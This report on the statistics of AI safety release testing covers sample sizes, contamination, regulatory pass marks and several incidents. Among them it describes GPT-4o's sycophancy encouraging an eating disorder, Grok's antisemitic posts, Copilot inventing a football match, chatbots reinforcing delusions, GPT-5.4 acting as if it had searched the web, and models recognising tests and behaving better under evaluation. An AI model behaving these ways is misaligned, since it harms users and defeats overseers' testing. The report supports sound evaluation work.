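The number of prompts matters even more. OpenAI doesn't give it for this table, but the two hate scores fit a set of 52 prompts, since 47 out of 52 is 0.904 and 43 out of 52 is 0.827. Larger sets, such as 104, would also fit. If there were 52 prompts, the net decline was four. The lowest possible p-value would then be 0.125, from four new failures and no improvements, so the fall in the hate score couldn't have been significant.

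OpenAI describes the categories without an asterisk as "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)". It is a common mistake to conclude that two models are equally safe because a test didn't rule out chance as the reason for the difference between them. A small test will rarely rule out chance even when the new model is clearly worse. Suppose that the responses to six of the 52 prompts became unacceptable and the responses to two became acceptable. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change would then run from 3 points better to 18 points worse.

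A developer could decide in advance how large a decline in score it would accept, say 3 points, and release the new model only if the data ruled out a larger one. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and drug regulators use it to compare a new treatment with an established one. The developer has to show that any decline is acceptably small, so a model can't pass just because the test had too few prompts to detect a larger one.

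If 15% of verdicts change between releases, a test needs about 1,000 prompts per category to give an equally safe model an 80% chance of passing with a 3-point margin. With 52 prompts, the margin would have to be about 13 points for the same chance.

Testing many categories makes a false alarm more likely. If nothing has changed and each of eight independent categories has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one shows a significant change is up to 34%. Chance could therefore explain a single borderline significant result, but it's a poor explanation for declines in six of the eight categories.

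### No failures in 1,000 trials

A perfect score can hide rare failures, as explained earlier, but it does put an upper limit on them. If a model fails independently on a share $p$ of prompts, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result still allows at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

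| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 53 | 5.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A model with no failures in 1,000 trials could still fail on about three in every thousand requests. A product that answers ten million similar requests a day could therefore fail up to 30,000 times a day.

The first row matters for OpenAI's extremism test because every extremism score in the GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 cards is consistent with a set of 53 prompts. If that is the right number, GPT-5.3 Instant's score of 1.000 was compatible with a true failure rate of up to 5.5%, and GPT-5.5 Instant's 0.943 meant three failures. A set of 53 prompts would be too small to show whether the drop between the two scores was real or due to chance.

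The formula also assumes the trials are independent, and test prompts often aren't. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 prompts by writing 50 templates and filling each one with 20 names or places. A model that handles one version safely will probably handle the other 19 safely too. If the results within a template have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 prompts carry roughly as much information as 95 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 3%. Running the same prompt 20 times has a similar effect.

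A bigger sample does not help with kinds of prompts that nobody included. Testing a model on a thousand blunt requests for hateful jokes does not show how it will respond when a user asks for a speech in the voice of a historical dictator.

### Why OpenAI made its tests harder

OpenAI used to report a set of "Standard" evaluations that, like XSTest, had become saturated, with its newer models getting almost everything right. If one model fails on 4 of 1,000 prompts and the next on 2, the failure rate may have halved, but at most six verdicts have changed, which is too few for McNemar's test to distinguish the improvement from chance.

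OpenAI replaced these tests with Production Benchmarks, which it built from difficult conversations in real ChatGPT use. It concentrated on cases that its existing models had not handled well. More answers fail on these cases, so differences between models are easier to see. The cases are also more realistic than prompts that researchers invent.

Switching to a harder test solves one problem but makes scores more difficult to compare and check. The old pass mark can't be used for the new test, because a model that scores 0.95 on hard prompts is very different from one that scores 0.95 on easy prompts. Outsiders can't rerun a test built from private conversations. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores from different system cards, since policies, graders and prompts all change. Readers who want to follow one category over several years have to rely on the older models that OpenAI chooses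 to include in each new table.

Developers continue to replace tests as models improve. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired two of its older tests of prompt injection because recent models had saturated them, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99% on one of the newer ones. Even a new test can produce incorrect scores. Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the original test incorrectly.

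### Changes without a base rate

Hard tests are useful for finding differences, but they don't measure how often users will encounter failures. Readers need the base rate, the share of ordinary answers that fail, to estimate that.

Google reports changes in percentage points without giving the underlying scores, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the relative change was or whether either model would have met a given pass mark. In spring 2025, for example, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash did 4.1 points worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on its automated test of text safety. If the violation rate rose from 0.5% to 4.6%, the newer model was about nine times as likely to break the rules. If it rose from 30% to 34.1%, the relative increase was small, but both models broke the rules about a third of the time.

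A relative change is unhelpful without the underlying rates. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card gives both. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the company took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the final answer from each and had the new model write another. An automatic grader then labelled the new answers. OpenAI repeated the process with GPT-5.5 so that any oddities of the method would affect both models.

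Violations of the sexual content policy were forecast to rise by 40%, from 0.05% of answers to 0.07%. In 100 million answers, that would mean about 70,000 violations instead of 50,000, before any filter removed them. OpenAI judged that the rate was still low and that the model met its safety bar, a judgment readers can use these figures to dispute.

Detecting a change in such low violation rates takes very large samples. A tester needs about 185,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% at the 10% significance level that OpenAI used. In 1,000 ordinary conversations, either model would produce less than one violation on average.

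The forecasts are uncertain too. When OpenAI compared its simulation of GPT-5.5 with the model's actual behavior, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rarer violations. The sample excluded images, as well as conversations from users who had opted out of data sharing. Some false alarms are also likely, because the significance level is 10% with no correction for the number of categories. And past conversations can't show how people will use a new model. If it is better at writing fiction, more people may ask it for erotic stories.

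OpenAI had published similar forecasts for GPT-5.5 but couldn't check them fairly afterwards because it had changed the method too much. Checking such forecasts deserves priority, since a forecast that is regularly accurate would be more useful for a release decision than another hard benchmark.

### Test prompts in the training data

Contamination can inflate scores on public test sets. A developer may train a model on published prompts, by accident or on purpose, and the model then does better on them than on new prompts of the same kind.

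Suppose a public test set has 500 harmful requests, 200 of which were in the model's training data along with good refusals. The model now refuses those 200 every time but still gives unsafe answers to 8% of requests it hasn't seen. It will give unsafe answers to 24 of the 500 requests, or 4.8%, and pass a release test that allows 5%. On 500 new requests, it would probably give about 40 unsafe answers and fail the release test.

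Searching the training data for exact copies of the prompts is a useful first check, but it misses translations and paraphrases. A better check is to write new prompts to the same specification and see whether the score drops. The new prompts must be as difficult as the originals, and they stop being new once somebody publishes them or trains a model on them.

Private test sets reduce the problem but don't remove it. A developer that sees its score on the same private test after every training run can gradually tune the model to that test, even if no prompt ever enters the training data. As a precaution, OpenAI took half the prompts in its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra from an automated attacker it had not used to produce training data, so the model couldn't have learned that attacker's patterns directly.

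A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the prompt. Developers look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz infers that tests will become more misleading, so a new model that scores the same as its predecessor may be worse. Such signs don't prove that the model would have answered differently had it not recognised the test. But prompts that look artificial now weaken a test, which is another reason to prefer cases from real use.

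### Requirements in China, the EU and the United States

China has the most explicit pass marks. In February 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee issued TC260-003, a technical document on basic security requirements for generative AI services. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over the document's main requirements on 1 November 2025. Both apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and list 31 risks, including content that threatens state power, discrimination, privacy violations and inaccurate answers in specialised fields such as medicine.

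A provider has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all the risks, and sample from it. It also needs separate banks of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. These are the main limits:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
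| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Together, the last two rows catch models that answer everything and models that refuse everything. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't pass by having the model avoid every sensitive subject. The model has to pass the content test separately under each of three methods: human review, keyword matching and a classifier.

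The numbers are less precise than they look. A service that answers 11% of possible questions unacceptably has about a 17% chance of meeting a 90% pass mark on a random sample of 1,000. More importantly, each provider writes its own question bank, and the mark is much easier to meet with easy questions. GPT-5.5 Instant would have missed a 90% mark in five of the eight categories on OpenAI's hard prompts, but it might have passed comfortably on ordinary ones. The Chinese authorities can also test a service with their own questions, which limits how much a provider gains from an easy bank.

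"GB/T" marks a recommended standard, not a law. But China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register, and regulators use the standard to judge those assessments. The pass marks are therefore close to compulsory for a company that wants to launch a public chatbot in China. They enforce political censorship as well as safety, since the first group of risks covers content that violates "core socialist values".

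The EU has binding law but no comparable numbers. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. A month earlier, the European Commission published a code of practice that providers can follow to show compliance. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must meet the law in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

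That chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk. Signatories have to define measurable risk levels, explain how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and hold back a model if its risks are not. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer chooses the limits, so a decline in a gore or hate score like GPT-5.5 Instant's would not breach any figure in the code, and ordinary rudeness falls largely outside this chapter. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, so a developer that ignored its own criteria would be taking a legal risk.

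In the United States, the closest equivalent is NIST AI 600-1, a guide to the risks of generative AI from July 2024. It is broader than the EU chapter and covers hateful and violent content, obscene material and "confabulation", NIST's word for hallucination. It suggests that organisations set minimum thresholds and review them when deciding whether to deploy a system, but it doesn't propose any values. The guide is voluntary. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is binding on large developers. It requires them to publish their safety frameworks and reports on catastrophic risks, but it doesn't set a minimum score for toxicity or factuality.

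| | Who sets the content pass mark | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | The standard, though providers write the questions | Recommended standard that regulators use in compulsory assessments |
| EU code of practice | The developer, mainly for severe risks | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| NIST AI 600-1 | The organisation, if it follows the advice | None |

China's paired limits on unsafe answers and needless refusals are a sensible model for a developer's release test. The developer could also explain its criteria, as the EU requires companies to do, which would expose a pass mark that is too easy. Neither step would help much unless the developer published the number of test prompts and how it chose them.

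## Harmful outputs that passed testing

A model can pass every test its developer runs and still cause harm after release. Sometimes the developer had no test for the behaviour, overruled a warning, or changed the product after testing it. In other cases, people used the model in ways unlike those tested. Unlike EchoLeak, the cases below didn't depend on an attacker hiding instructions in an email.

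### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them even when agreement could hurt them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT responded with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

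That reply is polite and makes no factual claim a grader could check, so it would probably have passed toxicity and factuality tests. A self-harm test might have caught it, but only if the prompts included people asking for encouragement.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a model by rewarding answers that score well on several signals, such as correctness and safety. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

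The update went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Results generally looked good |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Covered mainly malicious users, with no test for sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |

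The expert testers didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but none of this work was part of the release process. The company therefore had to weigh good test results against the concerns of a few testers. It released the update because users in the trial responded well, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

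The trial was weak evidence on this point because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, which its trials also measured. A model that had learned to please people would do well in such a trial, however many people took part. Using one classifier both to filter a model's training data and to grade the model creates much the same problem.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT's model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

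OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial went well. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress. Other changes included an early trial for volunteers and public notice of smaller updates.

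These changes are sensible, but they don't settle how many uneasy testers should be enough to stop a release. Turning a vague complaint into a measurement would help. If testers feel that a model agrees too readily, they can write pairs of prompts in which two users take opposite sides of the same argument, then count how often the model agrees with both.

### Grok's new instructions

On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI apologised later that week. In a statement quoted by The Post Millennial, it traced the posts to a change made at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, which accidentally restored old instructions. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*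 reports that one of these instructions described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. xAI said the change also made Grok susceptible to the views in existing X posts, including extremist ones.

The faulty code was live for 16 hours. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as calling the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

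This explanation may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had already edited Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each change contributed, but either way, the likely trigger was a change to the text that the model received.

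A test of the model alone can't cover such a change. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. But that text includes the developer's instructions and any retrieved posts as well as the user's message. The failure rate therefore depends on the instructions and the added material as well as the weights. A release test measures the rate for one set of instructions, and it can be very different for another, even with the same weights. In the *DecodingTrust* experiment described earlier, new instructions made GPT-4 far more toxic. OpenAI relied on the same effect when it edited ChatGPT's system prompt to make GPT-4o less sycophantic.

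Developers should therefore rerun their safety tests whenever they change the instructions, just as programmers do after changing code. Tests for a bot that replies in public should include threads that already contain extremist posts. A few hundred automated prompts would probably have exposed a failure as obvious as Grok's.

An output filter would have been a second safeguard, because it checks the finished text regardless of the instructions behind it. In its first response, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), xAI said it had taken action "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". This suggests that any earlier filter wasn't working well enough.

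### An invented football match

In January 2026 Craig Guildford, the head of West Midlands Police in England, admitted that the force had used a false claim from Microsoft's Copilot. The claim helped justify banning fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham the previous November. Copilot had invented an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, and the police had included it in their intelligence. According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, Guildford had repeatedly told Parliament that the force had not used AI.

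The police inspectorate examined the case, and its head, Andy Cooke, wrote to the Home Secretary on 14 January (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*). Besides the invented match, the inspectorate found confirmation bias, which means seeking out evidence for a view one already holds (Police Professional, *'Confirmation bias' influenced WMP's recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*). By 26 August, the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), was investigating the conduct of Guildford, who had left the post, and of three officers and a staff member.

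A factuality benchmark would have counted the invented match as one wrong answer among thousands. The harm from such an error depends on where the answer is used, which a model's developer can't fully predict. Journalists had already found errors in Copilot's news answers, so it was hardly surprising that it made mistakes. Organisations usually rely on a person to catch such errors, but people are less likely to check a claim that supports what they already believe. Any list of past fixtures would have shown that the match never took place, so a rule that someone must open an independent source for every claim taken from a chatbot would have been more useful here than a slightly better model.

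### The state lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI in separate state courts, alleging that it had broken consumer protection laws. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) names Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks. Iowa alleges that the chatbot has coached people to kill themselves. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. The states have yet to prove these claims.

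OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and limits on what teenagers can see. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company also said nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average.

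Those figures describe typical use, while the lawsuits are about severe cases that may be rare. If 95% of teenagers spent 8 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 5% spent two hours, the average would still be under 14 minutes.

Tests of the teenage version also produced mixed results. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of its tests for users under 18. A month later the non-profit Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Both results could be right, because OpenAI compared a new model with an older one, and a model can improve on its predecessor without being safe enough for children.

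### Long conversations

Several of the states' allegations describe trust that builds over time, which a test with one request and one answer can't reproduce. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real chats from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm connected with chatbot use. The researchers selected 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long. For each user message, they gave a model the original conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply. GPT-5.1 then labelled the reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

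GPT-5.4, from 2026, showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages to the conversation raised the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

One reason may be that chatbots tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that this tendency did more to sustain delusional content than either the chatbot's influence on the user or the user's influence on the chatbot. Moore and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of conversation length from that of the chatbot's earlier behaviour. After they accounted for that behaviour, 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points.

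The rates don't measure how often ordinary users encounter these problems, because the researchers deliberately chose stretches of conversation in which a chatbot had behaved badly. In the original transcripts, most of which came from GPT-4o, 86.2% of the relevant replies were delusional, but GPT-4o's rate fell to 50.3% when it answered the same messages again. Some of that drop is to be expected after selecting the worst examples, and some may come from instructions or stored memories that the original product used and the test left out.

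Eighteen people are a small and unusual sample, and the grader's labels matched human labels only 78% of the time. A newer model also had to continue a conversation that an older one had already led astray, and might never have reached that point by itself. The increase with longer conversations is therefore better evidence than any single rate.

Other studies find a similar decline over much shorter exchanges. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third. The cause may be mounting pressure rather than length, since a user who keeps asking for something harmful adds pressure with each message. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) also found that a safe first answer doesn't guarantee safe later ones. It attributes the decline to persistence but doesn't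 try to isolate the effect of length.

OpenAI now tests its models in long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and reports the share of the model's messages that follow its policies. Because the conversations are long, many of them can contain a failure even when the failure rate per message is low, just as many long answers can contain an error when the error rate per claim is low.

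### Comparing test scores with real use

The most direct way to check whether a test predicts a model's behaviour is to count how often that behaviour occurs once people use the model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They studied a method that replays past conversations with a new model, which OpenAI later used for GPT-5.6, and compared its forecasts with the hard-prompt tests in OpenAI's system cards.

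For content that breaks OpenAI's policies, there were 13 cases in which the real violation rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replays predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them and the hard prompts in 7. Here are four of the 13:

| Content and models | Failures on hard prompts | Replay, per 100,000 answers | Real use, per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
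| Hate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 15.9% to 2.1% | 37.9 to 27.6 | 38.0 to 17.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 2.1% to 2.9% | 26.2 to 15.9 | 24.9 to 15.9 |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0% to 0% | 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.8 to 4.6 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% to 3.9% | 56.2 to 37.8 | 53.0 to 88.7 |

Results on the hard prompts correctly predicted an improvement for hate but greatly overstated it. For violent wrongdoing, they predicted the wrong direction of change. For sexual content, both methods predicted a fall in violations, but the real rate rose by two-thirds. GPT-5.5 Instant's lower scores on hard prompts therefore don't show by themselves that users saw more violations.

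The comparison is a little unfair to the hard prompts. Three of their six misses were for extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the hard prompts predicted correctly in 7 of 10 cases and the replays in 9.

The replays did less well against the much simpler forecast that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and predictions in advance. The replays came closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate did for only 11 of 20 types of misbehaviour, and they were no more accurate on average. They were more useful when rates changed a lot, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates those will be.

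The evidence is also weaker than "registered in advance" suggests. The researchers improved their method after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results, then corrected errors in the data after looking. They warn against treating the final comparison with the hard prompts as confirmation of their hypothesis.

Some forecasts were far off. The researchers expected that in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, and OpenAI can fix these differences. The error was smaller for a more serious behaviour, encouraging emotional reliance. The forecast was 10.6 per 100,000 answers, slightly below the previous model's 12.6, but the real rate was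 32.1.

The sample left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had opted out of data sharing. The same graders labelled both the replays and the real conversations, so any kind of harm they couldn't recognise would go unlabelled in both, and the forecast would still look accurate. Like any sample, a replay can also miss very rare failures.

Replays also help because models can often tell a test from real use and may behave better when tested. GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

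Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. They are too inaccurate for a release decision but could help an outside auditor decide where to look.

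### Why counting incidents isn't enough

Cases like GPT-4o and Grok show that harmful outputs can pass testing, but not how much harm testing prevents. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety. The public record would look the same whether or not the model would have harmed people, so nobody can count the incidents this decision may have prevented.

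Incident records also lack a base rate. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, logs the police case from news reports (AI Incident Database's *West Midlands Police Reportedly Relied on Erroneous Copilot-Generated Intelligence* (2026)). Such reports seldom include how many similar questions a chatbot answered correctly. The number of recorded incidents can rise because models get worse, more people use them or journalists pay more attention.

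To estimate what a release gate prevents, a developer would have to compare the version that the gate rejected with the version it eventually released. Replaying the same past conversations through both would do this without exposing anyone to the rejected model. Let $r_0$ be the rejected version's violation rate, $r_1$ the released version's rate, $n$ the number of answers per day, and $d$ the number of days before the developer would have noticed the problem and withdrawn the model. The number of violations prevented is roughly

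$$H = (r_0 - r_1)\,n\,d$$

Suppose the rates are 0.12% and 0.07%, the product gives 10 million answers a day, and the developer would have needed four days to react ($d = 4$). The gate then prevented about 20,000 violations. Better monitoring after release would reduce $d$ and make the gate less important. The gate would matter much more for a harm that nobody would notice for months, such as a slow increase in emotional reliance.

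A violation doesn't always harm someone, and replays can't show what a user would have done after reading the answer. To measure that, a developer could randomly assign users to two versions that both meet its existing safety standard, only one of which has passed a proposed new test. It would compare serious outcomes, such as conversations that turn to self-harm, instead of thumbs-up ratings. Serious outcomes are rare, so the trial would need a very large number of users, and the developer would have to stop it early if one version proved clearly more dangerous.
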